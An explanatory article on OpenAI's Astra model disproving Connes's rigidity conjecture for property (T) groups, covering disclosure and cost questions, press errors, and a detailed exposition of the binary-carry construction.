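In the acknowledgements, OpenAI thanks Popa for comments on the history of the problem and on how many groups can share a factor. It also thanks François Charles for reading the chapter and suggesting improvements.

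### Who did what

OpenAI says the model found the mathematical arguments, people then prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model afterwards translated each argument into Lean. OpenAI also writes in the announcement that its staff "helped" to formalise the proofs and prepare the manuscripts, so it is unclear how much of the Lean work people did. The company takes responsibility for the correctness of the results.

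The release did not include the prompts, which Willison (2026) asked to see in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a blog post with the same title as the announcement. The prompts matter for judging how hard the search was, because a request for a counterexample to Connes's conjecture, unlike a question about whether the conjecture is true, reveals which side to work on. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, also lists the amount of human guidance among the details OpenAI had not disclosed.

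### The $2,000 figure

OpenAI puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at "roughly $2,000 at Sol API rates". Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and Sol is GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI was already selling. Astra had no public price yet, so OpenAI converted the token count into dollars at Sol's price.

Sol then cost $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million tokens written, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's community forum. Two days before the release, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* confirmed that this price had not changed. At these rates, $2,000 pays for at most 67 million written tokens, or an average of 6.7 million for each of the ten results. OpenAI did not say how much of the total was spent on the Connes result.

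The $2,000 covers all ten solutions together. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) report this correctly, but Willison wrote that OpenAI spent less than $2,000 "on each one", which makes the total up to ten times too high.

The figure covers only the search for solutions, not the manuscripts and Lean certificates, which came later. It also excludes the cost of building the model, the work of the people involved, and the problems Astra failed to solve. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, wrote that "we did try other major problems without success" and that the company had not spent a lot on each problem. Brown did not say how many other problems OpenAI had tried.

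Marcus, in *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, called this "a numerator without a denominator". Il Foglio's *What can we learn from Astra's results on the ten maths problems?* (2026) reports that Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre in Santiago de Compostela, made the same point by remarking that the price of a winning lottery ticket doesn't tell you how much the player spent on tickets. The $2,000 is good evidence that a successful search can be cheap, but it is little help in estimating the cost of settling a conjecture chosen in advance, because the success rate is missing.

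The lack of data on failed attempts also affects comparisons with other models. Harvey reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, got the publicly available model Claude Fable to reproduce roughly half of the ten results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. But Alpöge used problems that Astra had already solved, so they were known to be within reach of an AI model.

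### How the model found the counterexample

The announcement describes the second volume as "a model's narration of its thinking process". According to its abstract, an AI model wrote the volume after reading the finished papers and the chains of thought (the text a model produces while it works on a problem). The volume is therefore a reconstruction, and the release does not include the chains of thought.

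According to OpenAI's reconstruction, the hard part was finding different groups with the same algebra that are also ICC and have property (T). Finding them without those two conditions was not an obstacle. The first attempt started from two different finite groups with the same algebra, such as Z/4Z and the Klein four-group, and tried to build each into a larger group. If the finite group is normal in the larger one, conjugation only permutes its finitely many elements, so each has finitely many conjugates and the larger group is not ICC.

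The next idea was to use infinitely many copies of the finite group and let K permute them, as in a wreath product. This loses property (T). When the finite group is abelian, one can see why by choosing a character of each copy (a homomorphism to the complex numbers of absolute value 1) independently at random, with probability 1 − ε of being trivial. The group acts on the square-integrable functions of these random characters. K only permutes the copies, so it preserves the probabilities and fixes the constant function 1. Any given element of the direct sum involves only finitely many copies. When ε is small, the characters of those copies are probably all trivial, so the element hardly moves the function 1. Letting ε tend to 0 therefore gives almost invariant vectors. A nonzero invariant vector would have to be zero except when all the characters are trivial, but with infinitely many copies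 this has probability 0.

Two other approaches were to glue group extensions along a common subgroup and to adjoin roots of existing elements. These led either to groups that still had finite conjugacy classes or to a matching of the abelian parts that did not respect the action of K. The reconstruction also sketches a construction from symplectic groups over the field with two elements. This seems to have been a second route to a counterexample, but OpenAI gives no proof and calls the binary carry more transparent.

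The breakthrough came from asking what structure of an abelian group A is preserved in L(A ⋊ K). The algebra depends on the characters of A as a probability space on which K acts, but not on how the characters multiply. Astra could therefore look for two different multiplications on a single probability space, both compatible with the same action of K, instead of looking for a way to match two groups. Adding pairs of bits with and without a carry gives two such multiplications on a space of four points.

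The remaining work was to extend this example to an infinite space with a suitable group K. K had to act on vectors of bits but contain no elements of order 4, because the proof uses such elements to tell Γ₀ from Λ. Choosing the abelian group D "took some work", because a more obvious construction from quadratic expressions would have obscured terms needed to prove property (T). OpenAI calls property (T) the "most delicate remaining issue", because the wreath products had failed at this point. The estimate used to prove it works for matrices of size 4 × 4 and larger but not for 3 × 3, so K consists of 4 × 4 matrices. The infinite family appears last, as a refinement of the pair Λ and Γ₀.

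The reconstruction also contains some arguments the paper leaves out. It explains separately why Λ and Γ₀ are ICC and have property (T), then notes that proving this for Λ is enough. The paper proves these properties directly only for Λ.

The failed attempts are not in Chapter 4 of the paper, so they presumably come from the chains of thought. But from the choice of K onwards, the reconstruction follows the paper almost section by section. The model that wrote the reconstruction had read the paper, so this part is weaker evidence for the order in which Astra had the ideas.

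### Credit and a mix-up in the press

OpenAI says people should not claim authorship of a proof that an AI system generated entirely, because this would misrepresent both what the system did and what human intellectual work is. The announcement refers to the Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026. According to Il Foglio's summary of the declaration, mathematicians should disclose their use of AI, cite earlier work accurately and not overburden reviewers.

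OpenAI disclosed its use of AI, but its citations of earlier work drew two complaints, neither about the disproof of Connes's conjecture. The mathematician Steven Miller accused the company of failing to credit a 2016 paper by Miller and Henry Cohn for a key step in the sphere-packing chapter. Specialists also traced two main ingredients of Chapter 3 to papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, nevertheless praised the way Astra had combined them, and Scientific American quotes Thom calling the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

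Il Foglio also documents that OpenAI changed its announcement. OpenAI first wrote that the ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and later called them long-standing open problems instead. The original wording was doubtful for Connes's conjecture too, because Chifan and colleagues had found W*-superrigid groups with property (T) in 2021.

Chapter 3's non-sofic group and Chapter 4's disproof of the Connes rigidity conjecture are separate results, but some press coverage merged them. Harvey wrote that Astra had constructed a non-sofic group, "disproving Connes's rigidity conjecture". A group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can imitate any finite part of its multiplication table with an arbitrarily small error. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and nobody knew whether every group was sofic until Chapter 3 gave a counterexample, a group of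 9 × 9 matrices over a ring called the binary Leavitt algebra. Both chapters use property (T) and the 2010 theorem of Ershov and Jaikin-Zapirain, but neither proof depends on the other. Λ and all the Γₙ are sofic because they are residually finite, which means that for every non-identity element, some homomorphism to a finite group sends it to a non-identity element.

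## Why different groups can have the same algebra

OpenAI's counterexample relies on the fact that L(A ⋊ K) depends on the characters of A only as a probability space on which K acts. The proof starts with the algebra of A alone.

### Characters and Haar measure

A character of an abelian group A is a homomorphism χ from A to the complex numbers of absolute value 1. Under pointwise multiplication, the characters of A form an abelian group Â, the Pontryagin dual of A.

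A character of Z/2Z sends the element 1 to a number whose square is 1, so there are two characters, one for each sign. A character of Z/4Z sends 1 to one of the fourth roots of unity 1, i, −1, −i. Multiplying characters multiplies these roots, so the dual of Z/4Z is also cyclic of order 4. A character of the Klein four-group Z/2Z × Z/2Z assigns a sign to each of the two generators, so the dual is another Klein four-group.

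For the integers, χ(1) can be any point z on the unit circle, and then χ(n) = zⁿ. The dual of Z is therefore the circle. For an infinite sum of copies of Z/2Z, a character is given by any choice of one sign per copy, so the dual consists of all infinite sequences of bits (0 for a plus sign, 1 for a minus sign), added coordinate by coordinate.

If A is countable, Â is a compact group, in which two characters are close when they nearly agree on a large finite part of A. Pontryagin's duality theorem recovers A from Â. Each a in A gives a function on Â,

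u_a(χ) = χ(a),

and these functions are exactly the continuous characters of Â. The recovery uses the multiplication on Â, because without it one can't tell which functions are characters.

Every compact group has exactly one probability measure that does not change under translation. This is called Haar measure. On a finite group with n elements, it gives each element probability 1/n. On the unit circle it is arc length divided by 2π, and on the group of infinite bit sequences it is the distribution of independent fair coin tosses.

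### The algebra of an abelian group

The integral of u_a over Â is 1 if a = 0 and 0 otherwise. If a ≠ 0, some character ψ satisfies ψ(a) ≠ 1. Translating u_a by ψ multiplies it by ψ(a) but leaves its integral unchanged, so the integral must be 0.

Since u_a times the complex conjugate of u_b is u_{a−b}, it follows that the functions u_a are orthonormal. They also span a dense subspace of L²(Â), the Hilbert space of square-integrable functions on Â. The Fourier transform, which sends δ_a to u_a, is therefore a unitary map from ℓ²(A) to L²(Â). It turns the shift λ(b), which sends δ_a to δ_{a+b}, into multiplication by u_b. The weak limits of combinations of these multiplications are the multiplications by bounded measurable functions, so

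L(A) ≅ L^∞(Â),

where L^∞(Â) is the algebra of bounded measurable functions on Â. The trace becomes the integral.

If A has four elements, Â has four points, so a function on Â is a list of four complex numbers. Z/4Z and the Klein four-group therefore both have the algebra C⁴. Diagonalising matrices gave the same result in the first section.

The same reasoning gives an explicit isomorphism between the algebras of Z and of the infinite sum of copies of Z/2Z. Each sequence of bits b₁b₂b₃… is a binary expansion of a number t between 0 and 1, and we map it to the point e^{2πit} on the circle. This map turns fair coin tosses into arc length, and it is one-to-one except on a set of probability 0, where numbers have two expansions. It therefore identifies the bounded functions on the two duals, but it does not preserve the group laws. Adding the sequence 0100… to itself coordinate by coordinate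 gives 0000…, while addition on the circle carries the 1 and gives ¼ + ¼ = ½, which is 1000… in binary.

### Crossed products

Suppose a countable group K acts on a probability space X and preserves the measure. The crossed product L^∞(X) ⋊ K is a von Neumann algebra generated by the bounded functions f on X and one unitary v_k for each k in K, with the relations

v_k v_h = v_{kh} and v_k f v_k\* = f(k⁻¹ · ).

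The second relation means that conjugation by v_k moves a function the way k moves the points of X. Every element is a sum Σ f_k v_k, much as in L(K), but the coefficients f_k are functions instead of numbers. The trace of an element is the integral of f₁, the coefficient at the identity of K.

Concretely, take the Hilbert space L²(X) ⊗ ℓ²(K). Its vectors are combinations of vectors ξ ⊗ δ_g, where ξ is a function on X and δ_g marks the position g in K. A function f on X sends ξ ⊗ δ_g to fξ ⊗ δ_g, and the unitary v_k sends it to ξ(k⁻¹ · ) ⊗ δ_{kg}.

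Now let K act on an abelian group A by automorphisms. It also acts on the characters, by

(k·χ)(a) = χ(k⁻¹·a).

This action preserves Haar measure. Each k acts on Â as an automorphism, so it carries Haar measure to a translation-invariant probability measure, and Haar measure is the only such measure on Â.

The identity behind the counterexample is

L(A ⋊ K) ≅ L^∞(Â) ⋊ K.

The proof applies the Fourier transform to the A-coordinate only. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, Anthropic's paper on a different counterexample, writes the map out for a more general class of groups. For a semidirect product, let U be the unitary map from ℓ²(A ⋊ K) to L²(Â) ⊗ ℓ²(K) with

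U δ_{(a, g)} = u_a ⊗ δ_g.

U is unitary because it sends one orthonormal basis to another. Every element (b, k) of A ⋊ K is the product of (b, 1) and (0, k), so we only need to check what U does to these two kinds of element.

1. Since (b, 1)(a, g) = (b + a, g), the shift by (b, 1) sends u_a ⊗ δ_g to u_b u_a ⊗ δ_g. This is multiplication by the function u_b.
2. Since (0, k)(a, g) = (k·a, kg), the shift by (0, k) sends u_a ⊗ δ_g to u_{k·a} ⊗ δ_{kg}. But u_{k·a}(χ) = χ(k·a) = (k⁻¹·χ)(a) = u_a(k⁻¹·χ), so this is the unitary v_k.
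3. The functions u_b generate L^∞(Â). The operators in the first two steps therefore generate the whole crossed product, and they also generate L(A ⋊ K).

For example, let K = {1, −1} act on Z by multiplication. The dual of Z is the circle, and −1 acts on it by sending z to its complex conjugate. Translation by 1 becomes the function z, and translation by −1 becomes its conjugate. Their sum is twice the real part of z. The action of −1 leaves this function unchanged, so it commutes with everything in the crossed product. It is the same central element that came from a finite conjugacy class in the first section.

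### When two groups give the same crossed product

The definition of L^∞(Â) ⋊ K uses the points of Â, their measure and the action of K on them, but not the multiplication of characters. This gives a criterion for two semidirect products to have the same algebra.

Let K act on two countable abelian groups A and B. Suppose θ is a measure-preserving bijection from Â to B̂, up to sets of measure 0, that respects the actions of K:

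θ(k·χ) = k·θ(χ) for every k in K and almost every χ.

Then L(A ⋊ K) ≅ L(B ⋊ K).

The proof uses the map that sends ξ ⊗ δ_g to (ξ∘θ⁻¹) ⊗ δ_g, which is unitary because θ preserves the measure. Conjugation by this map turns multiplication by f into multiplication by f∘θ⁻¹, and each v_k for A into the v_k for B because θ respects the actions. It therefore carries one crossed product onto the other.

If θ also respects multiplication, duality makes A and B isomorphic in a way that respects the actions of K. The two semidirect products are then isomorphic too, so the criterion can't give a counterexample. But as OpenAI stresses, θ doesn't have to respect multiplication. Zhou calls this the mechanism behind both OpenAI's counterexample and Zhou's own. Anthropic's pair needs an extra twist in the crossed product, because one of its groups is not built as a semidirect product.

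The condition on the actions is a serious restriction. Reading bits as a binary expansion matches the dual of Z with the dual of the infinite sum of copies of Z/2Z, but this matching fails the condition for Z ⋊ {1, −1}. There, −1 acts on the dual of Z by complex conjugation, which replaces t by 1 − t and so flips every bit in the expansion. This flip is not an automorphism of the group of bit sequences, since it moves the identity 0000… to 1111….

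### Two additions on four points

The smallest example of two different group laws on one space uses the four pairs of bits (x, y). Coordinatewise addition gives the Klein four-group:

| + | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0,0) | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) |
| (1,0) | (1,0) | (0,0) | (1,1) | (0,1) |
| (0,1) | (0,1) | (1,1) | (0,0) | (1,0) |
| (1,1) | (1,1) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (0,0) |

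The other law adds a binary carry:

(x, y) + (x′, y′) = (x + x′, y + y′ + xx′),

where the sums on the right are modulo 2. Its table is

| + with carry | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0,0) | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) |
| (1,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) | (0,0) |
| (0,1) | (0,1) | (1,1) | (0,0) | (1,0) |
| (1,1) | (1,1) | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) |

This is addition modulo 4 if (x, y) stands for the number x + 2y, so that x is the units digit and y the twos digit. For example, (1,1) + (1,1) = (0,1) means 3 + 3 = 6, which is 2 modulo 4. The product xx′ is the digit carried from the units place, which is 1 exactly when x = x′ = 1. The tables differ only in the four entries where this happens.

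Each row of either table lists all four points once, so every translation permutes the points. Haar measure therefore gives each point probability ¼ under both laws. With K trivial, the identity map satisfies the criterion, although it isn't a group homomorphism.

The difference between the laws reappears in the characters. For coordinatewise addition they are the functions 1, (−1)^x, (−1)^y and (−1)^{x+y}. With the carry they are the powers of

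w = i^{x+2y},

which has the values 1, i, −1, −i at the four points in the order of the tables. Each set of four functions is a basis of C⁴, and the two sets have only 1 and w² = (−1)^x in common. As the first section noted, w is a linear combination of elements of the Klein four-group. Explicitly,

w = ((1 + i)/2)(−1)^y + ((1 − i)/2)(−1)^{x+y}.

### What the four points leave unsolved

Z/4Z and the Klein four-group are finite, so they are not ICC and do not refute Connes's conjecture. To use them, one has to build them into larger groups A ⋊ K, and K must then act by automorphisms of both group laws. On four points this leaves very little choice. Swapping x and y respects coordinatewise addition but not addition modulo 4, because it exchanges 1 and 2, which have orders 4 and 2. The only permutation other than the identity that respects both laws is

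(x, y) ↦ (x, x + y),

which exchanges 1 and 3.

Even when K respects both laws, the larger groups can be isomorphic. For example, suppose K has two elements and the non-identity element acts by this permutation. For both laws, the semidirect product of the dual group with K is the group of eight symmetries of a square. The Klein four-group has no element of order 4, but its semidirect product with K does. OpenAI avoids this problem by choosing a K whose only element of finite order is the identity, so every element of finite order in A ⋊ K lies in A.

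Different groups with the same algebra are easy to find if they have to meet only one of the conjecture's two conditions, ICC and property (T). Let K be the group of matrices in SL₃(Z) that equal the identity modulo 3. K has finite index in SL₃(Z), so it is ICC and has property (T), and by a lemma of Minkowski its only element of finite order is the identity. The direct products Z/4Z × K and (Z/2Z × Z/2Z) × K have the same algebra, by the criterion with K acting trivially. They are not isomorphic, since only the first has elements of order 4. Both have property (T) because they contain K with finite index, but neither is ICC.

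The wreath products Z/4Z ≀ K and (Z/2Z × Z/2Z) ≀ K are ICC and differ in their elements of order 4, but they lack property (T) by the earlier argument with random characters. In the Bernoulli action that Ioana and colleagues use to describe the algebras of these groups, each element of K carries one of the four points. One can switch between the two additions at every position at once, and the criterion applies because K only permutes the positions.

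To get both conditions together, K has to mix the bits and not merely permute them, and this interferes with the carry. Suppose K contains an element that replaces the bit x₁ by x₁ + x₂. The carry for the new bit is

(x₁ + x₂)(x₁′ + x₂′) = x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′ + x₁x₂′ + x₂x₁′.

The first two terms are the old carries for x₁ and x₂, but the last two are new. A space with one carry digit per bit has no place to record them, so OpenAI's construction adds a digit for each pair of bits.

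## The binary-carry construction of the first two groups

Λ and Γ₀ are both semidirect products A ⋊ K, with the same torsion-free group K but different infinite abelian groups A. The duals of the two abelian groups are the same probability space with two different group laws, and K acts on this space by automorphisms of both laws.

### The acting group K

Let Z[t] be the ring of polynomials in t with integer coefficients, and for a prime p let F_p be the field of integers modulo p. K consists of the matrices g(t) in SL₄(Z[t]) whose constant terms form the identity matrix modulo 3:

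K = {g(t) ∈ SL₄(Z[t]) : g(0) ≡ I (mod 3)}.

Let Eᵢⱼ again be the matrix with a single 1 in row i and column j. Then K contains I + 3E₁₂ and I + tE₁₂ but not I + E₁₂. Setting t = 0 and reducing modulo 3 maps SL₄(Z[t]) onto the finite group SL₄(F₃), and K is the kernel of this map. Its index in SL₄(Z[t]) is therefore the number of elements of SL₄(F₃), which is 12,130,560. The proof that K has property (T) uses the fact that this index is finite. The index would be infinite if all the coefficients, and not only the constant terms, had to agree with the identity modulo 3.

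K is torsion-free. The proof starts with the case of integer matrices, which is Minkowski's lemma. Suppose an integer matrix A ≠ I is congruent to I modulo 3 and has finite order. Some power of A has prime order p, so we may assume that A itself does. Write A = I + 3ʳB, where r ≥ 1 and 3 does not divide every entry of B.

- If p ≠ 3, then I = Aᵖ ≡ I + p·3ʳB modulo 3ʳ⁺¹, so 3 divides every entry of pB and hence of B.
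- If p = 3, then expanding A³ = I and dividing by 3ʳ⁺¹ gives B + 3ʳB² + 3²ʳ⁻¹B³ = 0, so 3 again divides every entry of B.

Both cases contradict the choice of B. The lemma fails for the prime 2 because −I is congruent to I modulo 2 and has order 2.

Now let g(t) be an element of K with g(t)ᵐ = I for some m ≥ 1. Then g(0)ᵐ = I, so g(0) = I by the lemma. If g(t) is not the identity, we can write g(t) = I + tʳA(t) with r ≥ 1 and A(0) ≠ 0, and then

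g(t)ᵐ ≡ I + m tʳA(0) modulo tʳ⁺¹.

But mA(0) is a nonzero integer matrix, so g(t)ᵐ ≠ I, which is a contradiction.

### The map onto SL₄(F₂[t])

Reducing every coefficient modulo 2 maps K onto the group Q = SL₄(F₂[t]). For any polynomial f in Z[t] and any i ≠ j, the matrix I + 3fEᵢⱼ belongs to K and reduces to I + fEᵢⱼ because 3 is odd. So the image contains all such matrices I + fEᵢⱼ over F₂[t], and these generate Q.

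Zhou uses the Euclidean algorithm to prove the corresponding statement for 3 × 3 matrices, and the argument also works for 4 × 4 matrices. Multiplying a matrix on the left by I + fEᵢⱼ adds f times row j to row i. Since the determinant is 1, the entries of the first column have no common factor, so row additions can reduce the column to (1, 0, 0, 0). For example, if the column is (t + 1, t, 0, 0), adding the second row to the first gives (1, t, 0, 0), and adding t times the first row to the second gives (1, 0, 0, 0). The same procedure works on the remaining 3 × 3 block, then on a 2 × 2 block, and a few more row additions turn the matrix into I.

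All the later calculations with bits use only the image of K in Q. One might therefore try to use Q itself as the acting group. But Q has elements of order 4. Let

u = I + E₁₂ + E₂₃.

Since (E₁₂ + E₂₃)² = E₁₃, modulo 2 we have u² = I + E₁₃ and u⁴ = I. So (0, u) has order 4 in A ⋊ Q for any abelian group A on which Q acts. This would not make the two semidirect products isomorphic, but we would need another way to tell them apart.

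In K, the matrix I + 3E₁₂ + 3E₂₃ reduces to u but has infinite order. Its fourth power is

I + 12E₁₂ + 12E₂₃ + 54E₁₃,

which reduces to the identity modulo 2, so it acts trivially on the bits without being the identity of K. OpenAI calls this separation between the torsion-free group K and the calculations modulo 2 "essential".

### The vectors V and the symmetric tensors B

Let V = F₂[t]⁴, the set of columns of four polynomials with coefficients 0 or 1. The vectors tʲeᵢ form a basis of V over F₂, where e₁, …, e₄ are the standard unit vectors and j = 0, 1, 2, …. We list these basis vectors in some order as u₁, u₂, u₃, …. Each vector in V is a finite sum Σ xₐuₐ with bits xₐ.

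K acts on V by reduction modulo 2 followed by matrix multiplication. The running example will be the vector

v = e₁ + te₂ = (1, t, 0, 0)

and the matrix k = I + tE₂₁ in K. This matrix sends e₁ to v and leaves te₂ unchanged. It sends v back to e₁, because te₂ + te₂ = 0.

We can picture the tensor product V ⊗ V as the set of infinite tables of bits that contain finitely many 1s. The basis vectors label the rows and the columns. If x has bits xₐ and y has bits y_b, then x ⊗ y is the table with the bit xₐy_b in row a and column b. In particular, the table of v ⊗ v has four 1s, in the rows and columns of e₁ and te₂:

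v ⊗ v = e₁ ⊗ e₁ + te₂ ⊗ te₂ + (e₁ ⊗ te₂ + te₂ ⊗ e₁).

Let B be the span of all the squares x ⊗ x. Every square is a symmetric table, since xₐx_b = x_bxₐ, so B contains only symmetric tables. Conversely, any symmetric table is a sum of tables uₐ ⊗ uₐ with one 1 on the diagonal and tables uₐ ⊗ u_b + u_b ⊗ uₐ with two 1s off the diagonal. The first kind is already a square, and the second is a sum of three squares:

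uₐ ⊗ u_b + u_b ⊗ uₐ = (uₐ + u_b) ⊗ (uₐ + u_b) + uₐ ⊗ uₐ + u_b ⊗ u_b.

So B consists of all the symmetric tables. K acts on V ⊗ V by k·(x ⊗ y) = kx ⊗ ky. This action sends squares to squares, so it maps B to itself.

The abelian group for Λ is the direct sum D = V ⊕ B, with K acting on each part separately. D is a vector space over F₂, so every nonzero element of D has order 2.

### Why the dual of B consists of quadratic functions

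A character χ of a vector space over F₂ has only the values 1 and −1, so it has the form χ(w) = (−1)^{f(w)} for a linear function f with values in F₂. The dual of D is X × Y, where X is the set of linear functions ℓ from V to F₂ and Y is the set of linear functions q from B to F₂. The pair (ℓ, q) corresponds to the character

(x, w) ↦ (−1)^{ℓ(x) + q(w)}.

One chooses an ℓ in X by choosing the bit ℓ(uₐ) for each basis vector, with no restrictions. To choose a q in Y, one picks a bit qₐ = q(uₐ ⊗ uₐ) for each basis vector and a bit qₐ_b = q(uₐ ⊗ u_b + u_b ⊗ uₐ) for each pair a < b. On the square of x = Σ xₐuₐ, the value of q is

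q(x ⊗ x) = Σ qₐxₐ + Σ qₐ_b xₐx_b,

where the second sum runs over the pairs a < b. This is a quadratic function of the bits of x without a constant term. (A linear term counts as quadratic, since xₐ² = xₐ for a bit.) Every such function comes from exactly one q. With two bits x₁ and x₂, for example, one chooses coefficients for x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂, which gives 2³ = 8 functions. These are all the functions of two bits that vanish at (0, 0).

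Y therefore has a bit for each basis vector and a bit for each pair of basis vectors. The pair bits can now hold the cross terms x₁x₂′ + x₂x₁′, for which there was no place when K mixed the bits.

OpenAI warns against replacing B by the ordinary symmetric square, a quotient of V ⊗ V in which x ⊗ y and y ⊗ x are equal. In this quotient, (x + y) ⊗ (x + y) equals x ⊗ x + y ⊗ y, because the cross term appears twice and cancels modulo 2. For any linear function q on the quotient, q(x ⊗ x) would therefore be linear in x, so it could not equal a carry such as x₁x₂.

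The tensor product must also be over F₂, not F₂[t]. Over F₂[t], e₁ ⊗ te₂ and te₁ ⊗ e₂ would be equal. But a function ℓ in X can have unrelated values at e₁ and te₁, and likewise at e₂ and te₂, so the products of two such functions, which describe the carries, would not be well defined on the tensor product.

### The carry group C₀

The second group law on X × Y comes from functions on V with values in Z/4Z. For each pair (ℓ, q), define

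F_{ℓ,q}(x) = ℓ(x) + 2q(x ⊗ x) modulo 4,

where the bits ℓ(x) and q(x ⊗ x) stand for the integers 0 and 1. So ℓ(x) is the units digit of F_{ℓ,q}(x) in binary, and q(x ⊗ x) is the twos digit. Let C₀ be the set of all these functions. Different pairs give different functions, because the units digits determine ℓ, and the twos digits determine q on the squares, which span B.

If s and s′ are bits, their sum as integers is their sum modulo 2 plus 2ss′. Adding F_{ℓ,q} and F_{ℓ′,q′} at a vector x therefore produces the carry ℓ(x)ℓ′(x). This is a product of two linear functions of x, so it is quadratic and comes from an element of Y. Explicitly, let r_{ℓ,ℓ′} be the linear function on B that comes from

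x ⊗ y ↦ ℓ(x)ℓ′(y)

on V ⊗ V. On squares it has the value r_{ℓ,ℓ′}(x ⊗ x) = ℓ(x)ℓ′(x). The addition law is then

F_{ℓ,q} + F_{ℓ′,q′} = F_{ℓ+ℓ′, q+q′+r_{ℓ,ℓ′}}.

So C₀ is closed under addition. It also contains the zero function and the negative of each F in C₀, which is −F = 3F = F + F + F. C₀ is therefore a group, and in terms of pairs its law is

(ℓ, q) ⋆ (ℓ′, q′) = (ℓ + ℓ′, q + q′ + r_{ℓ,ℓ′}).

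The group law on the dual of D is the same without the term r_{ℓ,ℓ′}.

We can choose the values of ℓ and ℓ′ at the vectors of the running example so that the carry comes only from a pair bit. Suppose ℓ(e₁) = 1, ℓ(te₂) = 0, ℓ′(e₁) = 0 and ℓ′(te₂) = 1, and take q = q′ = 0.

| | e₁ | te₂ | v = e₁ + te₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F_{ℓ,0} | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F_{ℓ′,0} | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum modulo 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
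| Units digit of the sum, ℓ + ℓ′ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Carry, ℓ times ℓ′ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

There is no carry at e₁ or te₂, but there is one at their sum v. The formula for r_{ℓ,ℓ′} gives the same result. It is 0 on e₁ ⊗ e₁ and on te₂ ⊗ te₂, and on the remaining part of v ⊗ v it is

ℓ(e₁)ℓ′(te₂) + ℓ(te₂)ℓ′(e₁) = 1·1 + 0·0 = 1.

### K preserves both additions

K acts on functions by (k·F)(x) = F(k⁻¹x). Substituting the definition of F_{ℓ,q} gives

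(k·F_{ℓ,q})(x) = ℓ(k⁻¹x) + 2q(k⁻¹x ⊗ k⁻¹x) = F_{k·ℓ, k·q}(x),

where k·ℓ and k·q are the actions on X and Y that come from duality. So K maps C₀ to itself, and it moves the pair (ℓ, q) in the same way as it does in the dual of D. Each k also respects the addition of functions, since adding two functions and then rearranging the vectors gives the same result as doing these in the opposite order. K therefore acts by automorphisms of both group laws.

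Restricting the functions in C₀ to the three vectors e₁, te₂ and v gives a finite example. Each function becomes a triple (a, b, c) of numbers modulo 4. The units digit of c is the sum modulo 2 of the units digits of a and b, so a + b + c is even. Every triple with an even sum occurs, because one can choose the twos digits of a and b freely and then use the pair bit to adjust the twos digit of c. There are 4·4·2 = 32 such triples.

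Adding triples entry by entry modulo 4, which is the law with the carry, makes the 32 triples a group isomorphic to Z/4Z × Z/4Z × Z/2Z. Adding the two binary digits of each entry separately, without carrying, gives the direct sum of five copies of Z/2Z. For example, the sum of (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) is (1, 1, 2) with the carry and (1, 1, 0) without it. The matrix k exchanges e₁ and v and fixes te₂, so it sends (a, b, c) to (c, b, a). This map respects both additions because both work entry by entry.

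In the example, k turns the sum (1, 1, 2) into (2, 1, 1), so the carry moves from v to e₁. Before k acts, the only bit of Y equal to 1 is the pair bit for e₁ and te₂. Afterwards, the single bit for e₁ is also 1. These two bits cancel at v, so the twos digit there is now 0. The law still works after the matrix mixes the bits because Y contains both kinds of carry.

K permutes the vectors of V in the full construction too, so one might ask why C₀ does not contain all functions from V to Z/4Z. That larger set also has both additions, and K respects them. But the resulting groups would be built like wreath products, with an independent copy of Z/4Z for each vector, and they would lack property (T) by the earlier argument with random characters. In C₀ the values are not independent. They satisfy

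F(x + y + z) = F(x + y) + F(x + z) + F(y + z) − F(x) − F(y) − F(z)

modulo 4 for all x, y and z in V. The values of F at the basis vectors and at sums of two basis vectors therefore determine all the others. In fact C₀ consists of exactly the functions from V to Z/4Z that satisfy this identity, which gives another proof that it is a group and that K preserves it.

### Haar measure does not change

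On the dual of D, Haar measure is the distribution in which all the bits of ℓ and q are independent fair coin tosses. The same distribution is Haar measure for C₀. To see this, add a fixed element (ℓ′, q′) with the carry law:

(ℓ, q) ↦ (ℓ + ℓ′, q + q′ + r_{ℓ,ℓ′}).

Adding ℓ′ flips a fixed set of bits of ℓ, so the bits of ℓ + ℓ′ are still fair and independent. Once ℓ is known, q′ + r_{ℓ,ℓ′} is a fixed element of Y, so adding it to q also only flips certain bits. Which bits it flips depends on ℓ, but for every ℓ the resulting bits are fair and independent. Translation therefore leaves the distribution unchanged.

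C₀ is a compact group because it is a closed subset of the compact space of all functions from V to Z/4Z, so it has only one translation-invariant probability measure, the coin-tossing distribution. The map Φ that sends (ℓ, q) to F_{ℓ,q} is then a measure-preserving bijection from the dual of D to C₀ that respects the actions of K. Φ and its inverse are also continuous, since each value F_{ℓ,q}(x) depends on finitely many bits of ℓ and q, and each bit of ℓ or q depends on finitely many values of F_{ℓ,q}. OpenAI describes finding this map as "the conceptual breakthrough".

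### The dual group E₀

A semidirect product with K needs a discrete abelian group, and C₀ is compact. Let E₀ be the Pontryagin dual of C₀. Each vector x in V gives a character of C₀, namely

ε_x(F) = i^{F(x)}.

This is a homomorphism because C₀ adds functions value by value. K acts on these characters by k·ε_x = ε_{kx}. In the example, k·ε_{e₁} = ε_v, and ε_v equals i at F_{ℓ,0} and i² = −1 at F_{ℓ,0} + F_{ℓ′,0}.

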